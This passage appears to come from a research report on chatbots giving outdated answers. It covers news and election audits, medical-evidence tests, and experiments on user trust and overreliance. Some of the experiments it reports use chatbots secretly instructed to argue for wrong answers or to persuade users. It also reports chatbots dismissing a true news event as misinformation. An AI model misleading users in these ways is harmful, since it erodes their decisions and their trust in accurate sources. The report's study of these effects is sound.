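The EBU does not say how many of the roughly 90 answers about the pope were wrong. It does list the questions that caused the fewest significant issues, leaving sourcing aside, and the question about the pope is not among them. The highest rate on the list is 18%, for "Is Türkiye in the EU?" If the list is complete, at least 18% of the answers about the pope had a significant issue other than sourcing, even though the question is very easy. Some of those issues may have been something other than an outdated name.

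All four chatbots could search the web, so an old knowledge cutoff cannot fully explain these mistakes. In some cases the chatbot had the right page and misreported it. In May 2025, Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as only a possibility while citing a White House page with the correct information. In other cases the page was old. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

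Chatbots did worst on questions about changing stories. Again leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had struck two months before the test, but the toll had risen many times, so many outdated figures were online. The EBU had to choose its questions well in advance, so it included few stories that were still developing. Chatbots probably do worse on breaking news than the 20% figure reflects, as they did when Maduro was captured.

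Only the BBC had run the test before, in December 2024. Among the answers it assessed, the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25% in half a year. The EBU said in its press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's campaign for AI regulation, still relied on the 2025 figures. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o during the test, and OpenAI had replaced that model for free users by the time the results came out. The EBU's percentages are therefore best treated as describing chatbots in mid-2025.

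### Voting rules

American elections are an unusually good test for outdated answers because each state sets its own rules and often changes them between elections, and official websites give the correct answer. PBS reported that participants in a 2024 workshop asked five chatbots election questions and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. They did not count outdated answers separately.

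In June 2026, ahead of the November midterm elections, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, tested how six AI models answered questions about voting (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, all with web search available. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about supposed fraud. They put every question to every model once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers, 1,800 of them to the ordinary questions.

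Before grading, the researchers compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible problems, and seven analysts gave each answer one of four grades: accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, or inaccurate in some other way. An answer was outdated if it presented the arrangements for a past election, or the old version of a recently changed law, as current. This is close to this report's definition, except that an answer with both an old rule and an invented one received only one grade.

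In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, mostly because the models left out details that a voter would need. Outdated or otherwise inaccurate answers made up 18% of the Spanish answers, compared with 12% of the English ones.

DeepSeek gave outdated answers to 20% of the English questions, or about 30 of 150, while the other five models averaged about 3%. The overall average of 6% amounts to about 54 of the 900 English answers, so DeepSeek produced more than half of the outdated ones. In 36 answers, DeepSeek wrote as if the current election were in 2025. ISD's test method may have contributed to this. ISD tested every model except Muse Spark through the interface for software developers, which may lack the consumer app's system prompt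 and therefore today's date. People who use DeepSeek's own app might see fewer such answers.

Other outdated answers were about particular rules, and several models made the same mistakes.

| State | Outdated answer | Correct in June 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | A missing or wrong date on the envelope can void a mail ballot | A date error alone cannot void it | Court ruling, 2025 |
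| Arizona | Voters have five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature | Five calendar days | Temporary law for 2024–2026 |
| Arizona | The primary is on August 4 | July 21 | State moved the date in early 2026 |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over | Law of 2024 |

All six models gave the old Pennsylvania rule in at least one language, and all but Gemini gave the old Arizona deadline for signatures. De la Fuente and colleagues take the Arizona result as a sign that current information was hard to find, since models from different companies made the same mistake. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that old versions of a much-copied text outnumber the new one. In North Carolina, however, between 27% and 87% of answers were accurate and complete, depending on the model, so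 the information was available there but some models used it badly.

The harm depends on the rule. A voter who believes the old Pennsylvania rule will only take more care over the date. An Arizona voter who counts five business days from Tuesday, November 3, gets the following Tuesday, two days after the real deadline on Sunday. The Arizona rule is also unusual because it may change back. It covers elections only through 2026, so unless the state acts again, the answer that was outdated in June will then become correct.

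Some errors are hard to classify. Muse Spark twice gave November 4, 2026, as Election Day, and the analysts counted this as inaccurate because the election was on November 3. But the 2025 election was on November 4, so the model may have combined the 2025 day with the 2026 year. November 4, 2026, was never the correct date, even if the error came from old information.

Whether a model searched the web seems to have mattered a great deal. Only about a third of the answers without a cited source were accurate and complete, and de la Fuente and colleagues think that in most of these cases the model had not searched. If so, some of the errors came from the router's decision not to search.

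In the *Time* article *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) wrote that a new study found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers "incomplete or outdated". The figure and the date suggest that this is the ISD study, which found flaws in 29% of English answers. Outdated answers made up about a fifth of those flawed answers, so Nix's description could easily lead readers to overestimate how common they were.

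### How an error rate falls to zero

The States United Democracy Center, which supports state election officials, got much better results a few months earlier. For *AI and Elections* (2026), its researchers tested ChatGPT and the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. In September and October 2025, they asked how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were in each of six states. They found a factual error in 6.9% of Google's 216 answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281. In January and February 2026, they asked a longer list of questions, mostly about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found no factual errors in 402 answers. They did not count outdated answers separately in either round.

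Errors fell to zero partly because Google began, around February 2, to answer many election questions with only a list of links under a single standard sentence. Such an answer gives no deadline, so it can't give a wrong one. All 79 answers took this form in one of the three test conditions, which used a Google account with a history of reading articles that cast doubt on elections. ChatGPT also had no errors, although it kept writing full answers. OpenAI may have improved it, but the researchers had also changed the questions and dropped three states, and by January the dates of the 2026 elections had had longer to spread across the web.

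The zero also depends on what the researchers counted as an error. When they asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 89% of its answers. They graded these answers as incomplete rather than inaccurate, because the people ChatGPT did name were running. Yet a list that was complete in December but lacks the people who declared in January is outdated by the definition used here, if the chatbot presents it as the full field. The pattern across states suggests that this happened. In Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and more still filing, every written answer about the governor's race was incomplete, compared with 78% in Michigan and 44% in Pennsylvania. But a chatbot may also leave out minor candidates to save space, and nobody compared the lists with earlier versions of the field. The share of outdated answers in the second round could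 therefore be anywhere from zero to quite high.

The two organizations' tests also differed in difficulty. States United asked basic questions whose answers appear on many websites. More than half of ISD's ordinary questions concerned a single state's procedures, often ones that had recently changed, and ISD chose its ten states partly because of recent changes and lawsuits. ISD warns that its results describe these difficult conditions, not the whole country. It also graded an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a required step, which is a stricter standard than checking whether each stated fact was true.

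Two other tests had higher error rates but are weaker evidence about outdated answers. In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about many kinds of news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. Because one error is enough for an answer to fail, long answers are more likely to fail than short ones.

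For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six chatbots a still harder task. They asked for every race and candidate for addresses in every US county, and collected more than 3,000 guides. The chatbots often relied on inaccurate websites that seemed to have been written with AI themselves. The reporters present the mistakes as inventions, such as ChatGPT listing a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. However, Missouri did elect a senator in 2024, so if ChatGPT listed that year's candidates, its answer was two years out of date rather than fabricated.

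### Medical advice that has changed

The best-known study of outdated medical answers, *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), used only questions whose answers had changed. It drew them from the summaries of 16,501 reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 by Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials and updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 research questions more than once, and its conclusion changed for 512 of them, or one in three. For example, its 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and its 2019 review concluded that they may help a little.

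The researchers gave these 512 questions to eight models without web access, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had to classify the evidence as supporting the treatment or claim, refuting it, or insufficient. Depending on the model, between 32.0% and 40.6% of the answers matched the most recent outdated conclusion. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge.

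That conclusion is stronger than the results support. A model guessing at random among three options would pick the outdated one a third of the time, and the eight results fall on both sides of that rate. The models were also hardly better than chance at finding the current conclusion. Recall is the share of questions with a given correct answer that a model got right. Averaged over the three options, it ranged from 31% to 39% across the models, and guessing would give 33%.

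A model's tendency to favor one answer can also affect its score. Among the outdated conclusions, 237 were "insufficient evidence" and 152 were "supported", while among the latest ones 160 were "insufficient evidence" and 221 were "supported". A program with no medical knowledge would match the outdated conclusion 46% of the time if it always answered "insufficient evidence", and 30% of the time if it always answered "supported". Llama 3.3 had one of the lowest rates of outdated answers, 32.2%, which could mean that its knowledge was more current or only that it was more inclined to answer "supported".

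Vladika and colleagues have better evidence for their explanation than for their percentages. They read many of the models' written justifications and found that wrong answers most often came from relying on old studies, some more than ten years old. They also searched the open training data of OLMo 2, one of the eight models, and found more mentions of early Cochrane reviews than of recent ones, which have had less time to spread across the web.

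A later test on COVID-19 treatment seems to contradict this. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026) used 363 multiple-choice questions based on the changes between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guideline. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose cutoffs fall after the newer version, all chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, with earlier cutoffs, did worse.

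GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were near chance on one test and above 90% on the other, so the questions must account for most of the difference. Doctors, hospitals and newspapers widely discussed COVID-19 guidelines, whereas few people outside a specialty read an updated Cochrane review. It is also much easier to pick a specific recommendation from a list than to judge whether a body of evidence is "insufficient". A high score on a famous guideline is therefore weak evidence of how well a model has kept up with the rest of medicine.

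The COVID-19 test also provides weak support for its main claim, that fresh data alone improved the answers. The models with later cutoffs are newer and more capable in general, and GPT-5 would probably outperform GPT-3.5 even on medical questions whose answers had not changed. A fair test would have included such questions or compared two models that differ only in their cutoffs. The study does not report how many of the older models' mistakes matched the 2021 guideline, which would have separated outdated answers from random errors. Despite its title, it reports no measurement of users' trust. The newer guideline dates from June 2023, so a model could score perfectly without any information on how COVID-19 was treated in the three years that followed.

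### An ordinary user's chance of an outdated answer

None of these percentages is the probability that a person's next question will get an outdated answer. That probability is the product of two others:

P(outdated) = P(the answer has changed) × P(the chatbot gives an old answer, if it has changed).

*Facts Fade Fast* kept only questions whose answers had changed, so its first factor is 1. That factor is lower in ISD's test, where some questions concern rules that have stood for years, and the test's 6% result combines both factors. The second factor can be high even for recent models with web search. On the worst four of ISD's 150 questions, including the ones about Pennsylvania envelopes and Arizona signatures, 7 to 9 of the 12 answers were outdated or otherwise inaccurate. These extreme cases show how bad the results can get for a rule that has changed, rather than the usual results.

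The share of a person's questions whose answers have changed is unknown. It will be much higher for somebody who asks about taxes, visas or benefits than for somebody who uses a chatbot to polish emails. Suppose that a chatbot gives the old answer a third of the time when the answer has changed. If the answers to one in ten of a person's questions have changed, 3.3% of the chatbot's answers will be outdated, and the chance of at least one outdated answer in 20 questions is 49%. If the answers to only one in a hundred have changed, that chance is 6%. Both percentages are calculated as if the questions were independent, but a person who asks several questions about the same changed rule will tend to get outdated answers to all of them or to none.

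The test conditions bias the figures in different directions. ISD chose states with many recent changes, which raises its error rate, while the EBU largely missed the developing stories that chatbots handle worst. Vladika and colleagues switched off the web search that most people now have. In all the audits, researchers typed a prepared question into a fresh conversation, but real users add details, ask again and have saved histories. Adam Berinsky and colleagues at MIT are studying how much chatbots' election answers vary from user to user, but they told the *New York Times* that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

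The number of people exposed is easier to estimate. In the Reuters Institute's survey for 2026, which Advanced Television cites, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Even if only 3% of answers about voting rules are outdated, which was the average for the five better models in ISD's English test, many voters would get an old deadline or rule.

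## What outdated answers do to trust

A voter who gets an outdated deadline from a chatbot may believe it, doubt it or look it up. Researchers distinguish trust, the belief that the chatbot's answers are dependable, from reliance, which is behavior such as adopting an answer or acting on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) attributes this distinction to Lee and See. Experimenters usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording whether people take the chatbot's advice.

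People can distrust a chatbot and still rely on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) turned to AI more often than to human experts, even though they trusted the experts more. They called AI "terrible at math" but said it was their only option when they got stuck at 2 a.m.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar split. Undergraduates discussed five puzzles about science, logic and probability with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For one group, the chatbot was wrong in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer. In this group, 61% gave way, although on average they later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Each student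 had been especially unsure about the fifth puzzle, which probably made them easier to sway. A user who trusts a chatbot less after catching an outdated answer may therefore keep using it much as before.

### When the user does not notice

Users who don't notice that an answer is outdated have no reason to trust the chatbot less. The experiments on how well people spot wrong answers suggest that many errors go unnoticed, though they did not examine outdated answers separately.

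In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded how confident each model was in its answers, but didn't tell the participants.

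Participants generally overestimated how accurate the exam answers were, partly because they could not know how hard the questions were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants were also bad at telling which answers were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for participants' estimates and 50% for guessing.

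In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Answers that began with "I am not sure" lowered participants' estimates, and answers that began with "I am sure" raised them. Longer explanations also raised the estimates, but they didn't help participants pick out wrong answers any better than a nine-word answer with no reasons did. This matters for outdated answers because a chatbot can support them with details that used to be true. A chatbot explaining Pennsylvania's old rule on envelope dates, for example, could accurately describe the law as it stood before the court ruling.

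The researchers then used data from the second experiment to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They kept only the cases where it happened to match, rather than building such a chatbot. In those cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Matched wording would also do less for outdated answers, because a model that gives 97% probability to a former officeholder's name would write "I am sure".

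*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a much larger sample. The team showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. On a 1-to-5 scale, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Yet in the team's separate survey of 1,000 users, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy.

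One possible reason, which Magnus (2025) gives in *On trusting chatbots*, is that readers often judge a writer by style, because a person who can write like a physicist usually knows some physics. A language model can produce that style whether or not the content is true. Magnus's argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but it fits outdated answers well, since they may repeat what experts wrote at the time.

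Outdated answers also tend to agree with what the user already believes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that when a system agrees with people, they may put high trust in it without properly assessing its advice. A voter who remembers a rule from the last election will probably take it as confirmation when a chatbot repeats that rule, even if the rule has since changed.

Experience with a chatbot does little to help users judge its advice unless someone points out its errors. When participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the advice of an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and that of an always-wrong one 21% of the time. (The 61% above is higher, but it comes from a puzzle that students felt unsure about.) Without that feedback, they accepted the always-right chatbot's advice 38% of the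 time and the always-wrong one's 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Both chatbots had been told to persuade, so they were harder to resist than an ordinary chatbot that gives an old fact. Users often learn late, or never, that an answer was outdated. A voter may find out that a deadline was wrong only when the election office rejects the ballot.

### When the user finds out

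After participants gave their first ratings, Warren and colleagues told them whether the answer they had read was right. Among those who had seen some sign of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong, and rose by 0.45 points if it was right. The difference is probably due partly to most participants having already thought the answer was fairly accurate, so they learned little from hearing that it was correct. Trust fell most after wrong answers marked as highly confident. Outdated answers typically sound assured, and if that tone has the same effect as a high-confidence label, users who discover the error should lose a lot of trust in the chatbot.

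This loss of trust can last. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet money on an AI system's answers, and some groups saw a run of confident wrong answers early on. More than 20 questions after the run ended, the groups that had seen three to nine of these errors were still betting 13% to 22% less than a group that had seen none. The lasting drop in betting was no larger after nine errors than after five.

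Users describe milder effects when they recall their own experience. Of the 192 users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% reported that false answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known that chatbots make such mistakes, and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example. People who already expect errors trust chatbots less to begin with, so a false answer lowers their trust less.

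Unlike these studies, *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked about outdated answers in particular. It asked 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States which of five kinds of faulty answer they had encountered.

| Fault | Share of users who reported it |
|---|---|
| Oversimplified answers | 54% |
| Outdated information | 47% |
| Factual inaccuracies | 40% |
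| Misleading implications | 27% |
| Fabricated stories | 16% |

The paper's text gives 42% for outdated information, but its chart shows 104 of 220 people, or 47%. After getting faulty answers of any kind, 54% of the users kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

The survey cannot show how common outdated answers are. Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who had already noticed false or misleading answers, and people can't report outdated answers they didn't notice. The ranking also depends on the list the researchers drew up in advance. The students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) most often mentioned faulty citations, which were not on the survey's list, and fabricated information.

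"Outdated information" also had a looser meaning in the study than it has here. Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 of the users in early 2024, and the examples of outdated information they give include "It can only give information up to 2021" and "Anything recent, clueless". Both describe a chatbot that lacks recent information, not one that presents old information as current. In the third example, a user complained that ChatGPT sometimes made things up about current events, which is fabrication. The researchers also don't report which faults led people to cut back, so outdated answers may have had little to do with the 39%.

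### How trust recovers

Four of the 12 interviewees trusted ChatGPT less after running into its mistakes. Three others were wary or uncertain at first but came to trust it more as they saw its advantages. Even so, two of those three used it less for the tasks it had got wrong. Most interviewees checked answers more carefully when more was at stake.

How well trust recovers may depend on who corrects the mistake. In an experiment reported in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, either Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness 5.6 out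 of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when another source did.

Sen and Lee's experiment suggests that a chatbot loses more trust when a correction comes from outside than when it corrects itself. The experiment does not establish their conclusion that self-correction leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged, because they measured trustworthiness only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake. Corrections to outdated answers are likely to come from outside, because the model has no newer information unless it runs a new search. The user therefore tends to learn the truth from a news site, an official letter or another person.

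### Outdated answers compared with fabricated ones

No published experiment appears to have compared how outdated and fabricated answers affect trust. The closest is in *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), where 162 people read short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, the user objected, and the chatbot apologized and corrected it. In one conversation, the chatbot invented an academic reference, and in another, it gave a reservation time in the wrong time zone. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the time-zone mistake than after the invented reference. Their anger and wish to stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly between the two.

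A time in the wrong zone, like an outdated answer, would be right under other circumstances, whereas the reference never existed. But the conversations also differed in subject and stakes, and there was only one for each kind of mistake, so the result is only weak evidence that people forgive outdated answers more easily.

One reason users might forgive an outdated answer more readily than other errors is that it has an innocent explanation. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who talked to an always-wrong chatbot knew that it was often wrong but not why. They thought it about as likely that someone had told it to mislead them as that it was making errors. "The rule changed after the model's training" is an explanation that users can understand and check. Participants in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake,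 though they had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented the reference. Users might also be less forgiving of outdated answers. If a chatbot with web access names a dead pope as the current one, a user may decide that it has no excuse because it could easily have checked.

The larger difference is probably how often users discover the error. A user who looks up an invented reference will find nothing, but an old page may confirm an outdated answer. Trust may then rise as if the answer had been correct, by about half a point if the figure from Warren and colleagues applies here. Even a user who later learns the new fact may not count the old answer as an error, because the fact could have changed after the conversation.

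For these reasons, an outdated answer probably reduces trust in a chatbot less, on average, than a fabricated one. That protects the chatbot's reputation but leaves users open to the next outdated answer. Users who do notice an outdated answer may draw too narrow a lesson from it. The interviewee who found ChatGPT clueless about anything recent would know to check what it says about the news, but might not think to check a workplace limit for lead, which can also change but doesn't seem like news.

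### When a chatbot denies a true event

In January 2026, ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured and blamed the reports on misinformation. Denials like these could damage trust in the news outlets that got the story right. So far, this claim rests mostly on reasoning, which an example with made-up numbers can illustrate.

Suppose that a reader considers an event as likely as not, and then sees a report of it from an outlet that the reader believes is right 95% of the time. The reader is now 95% sure that the event happened. A chatbot then denies it, and the reader believes that the chatbot is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the outlet. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the event happened falls to

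(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 68%.

The reader now sees a 32% chance that the outlet published a false story, up from 5%. The calculation is correct, but the reader has misjudged the chatbot. A model that was trained before the event and has not searched the web would deny it whether or not it happened. Its denial is therefore not evidence, and the reader should still see a 5% chance that the story is false.

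Experiments support parts of this argument. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot won students over in 82% of the final conversations when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot that denies a news report may therefore persuade readers almost as easily when the report is true. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier work in which conversations with language models reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and such conversations could also reduce belief in true stories. Some people do use chatbots to verify information, as the 25 participants in a game about disinformation reported doing in *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025). However, the group was small and most of its members were graduates, so the result is weak evidence about the public.

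None of these experiments measured trust in news outlets, and there are reasons to expect a small effect for major events. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true claims had an advantage only when people were already very confident of their position, as someone who has watched footage of a raid would be. A reader who doubts a major story will also soon see it confirmed elsewhere, and is then likely to lose trust in the chatbot instead of the outlet. The risk to trust in the outlet is greater for events that few outlets cover, such as a product recall or a change to a local polling place, because the reader may see only one report.

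## What outdated answers do to decisions

An outdated answer harms someone only after several further steps. The user accepts the old answer, does not discover the error by checking, and acts on it, and the change then has to make a difference to the outcome. Once a user has received an outdated answer, the probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(accepts) × P(does not find the error) × P(acts) × P(the change matters),

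where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

The last factor can be very small. For example, the outdated Arizona deadline for fixing a mismatched signature was two days too late, on a Tuesday instead of a Sunday. Suppose that 1,000 voters get the outdated answer, 800 believe it and 600 of those never find the error. If ten of the 600 have a mismatched signature and two of those ten wait until Monday or Tuesday to fix it, two people lose their votes. These numbers are made up, but the same calculation for a wrong Arizona primary date would give a much larger loss, because the error would affect everyone who planned to vote in person on the day.

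Researchers have measured how often people accept wrong answers, which they call overreliance. Fewer studies have measured how often people check them. The experiments described here all used answers that were wrong for reasons other than being outdated, so their results apply to outdated answers only by analogy.

### Choosing a car from wrong figures

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a spring 2023 experiment in which 90 Americans chose vehicles for a delivery service. The researchers randomly gave 51 of them a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences, and the rest an ordinary search engine. Each of the five tasks named two SUVs, and the better one had more cargo space relative to its length, measured with the seats folded down. The last task always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the model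 tended to report that car's cargo space with the seats up.

On the first four tasks, people using the language model and people using the search engine both chose the right car more than 90% of the time. On the last task, only 47% of the language model group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine group. Over the whole experiment, the language model group took about half as long per task, 1.6 minutes instead of 3.4.

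The 47% who chose the correct car (24 people) did so because the model gave them accurate figures, not because they detected a mistake. Many of them got those figures after rewording the question or splitting it into parts. All 27 people who got the wrong figures chose the wrong car, and none of them asked again about a particular car or measurement. Both groups rated the reliability of their results about equally high.

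The model's mistake resembled an outdated answer in that the figure looked plausible and was a real measurement of the right car, but applied to a different situation. Although an ordinary search easily corrected this mistake, searching might work less well for a rule that many old web pages still misstate.

In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues marked numbers in the model's answers red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only the red marks, another also saw green marks on the more probable numbers, and a third saw plain text. On the hard task, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors.

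The colors worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those who had first asked for the whole comparison in one question, 15 of 31 in the colored groups asked a useful follow-up on the hard task, compared with at most 2 of 19 in the plain-text group. The warnings did not significantly lower people's ratings of the tool's reliability.

Such colors would probably help less with outdated answers, because they depend on the model's own probability, which can be high for an outdated answer. Asking again also worked unusually well in this experiment, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the hard task. A model that answers from memory is likely to repeat the same outdated fact.

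### Following wrong advice on puzzles

People also follow wrong advice when they could find the right answer by thinking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that quickly bring a tempting but wrong answer to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents.

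In the first of three studies, 359 people solved seven puzzles in a laboratory, and two thirds of them could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each time with a short justification. Those with access consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

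The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Comparing people's accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this problem.

| Puzzles solved correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

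The chatbot columns include puzzles on which people could have consulted the chatbot but did not. In the first study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on the other puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3/0.528) on those where people consulted it.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers to 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers had been wrong. In the second study, people followed wrong advice about as often with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle (72%) as without one (75%), so haste does not seem to be the main cause.

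In the third study, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, about twice as often as the others, but they still followed it more often than not. Their success rate was 19 percentage points lower than it was without a chatbot. Because they received both money and feedback, the study can't separate the effects of the two. A person asking about taxes or visas may have a lot of money at stake, but will rarely learn within seconds that the answer was out of date.

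Outdated answers may be even harder to reject than the wrong answers to these puzzles. Each puzzle contained everything a person needed to find the mistake, but a person can't work out by reasoning alone that a state has moved its primary. They can look up the date, though, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

Yazan and colleagues let 199 participants check a chatbot's answers as they worked through six questions, half of which the chatbot got wrong. A button beside the chatbot opened Google's results for the question. Participants also installed a browser extension that logged which pages they opened.

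Most participants either checked every chatbot answer or checked none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. Whether the chatbot's answer was right did not predict whether participants checked it. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open ordinary web pages.

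Many participants saw themselves as more selective than this. In written comments, 115 said they checked answers under certain conditions, often because an answer sounded wrong. An outdated answer rarely sounds wrong, especially to someone who remembers the old rule. Participants were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers when they said they knew the topic well, or when the chatbot had a warm, enthusiastic style.

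Checking ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. This result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. For example, when asked which non-primates first recognized themselves in a mirror, it named Asian elephants, although researchers had reported the same ability in dolphins five years earlier. Many web pages also name elephants, so searching could confirm the mistake. Outdated answers that remain on old pages pose the same problem, but a search should help more where an official website gives the current rule.

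Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues suggest it as a way to check answers, but their data only weakly support this advice. When the first chatbot was wrong, consulting another AI had no significant effect. People who often consulted another AI were more accurate overall, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where he or she used it more than usual. The advice could backfire for outdated answers, since all six models in ISD's election test gave the old Pennsylvania rule in at least one language.

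Ordinary users probably check less than these participants did. The researchers placed a search button on every page, paid a small bonus for accuracy and told participants they were recording the pages visited. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so the participants may also differ from the public in other ways.

More suspicion is also only a partial remedy. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they rejected more of its right ones too, which researchers call underreliance. A voter who distrusts a chatbot's correct deadline and follows an outdated leaflet instead can also lose the chance to vote.

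### Documented losses

People have lost money by acting on wrong answers from chatbots, but it is often unclear whether the answers were outdated. The clearest case is from Amazon, whose shopping website had several outages in early 2026. Amazon said one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

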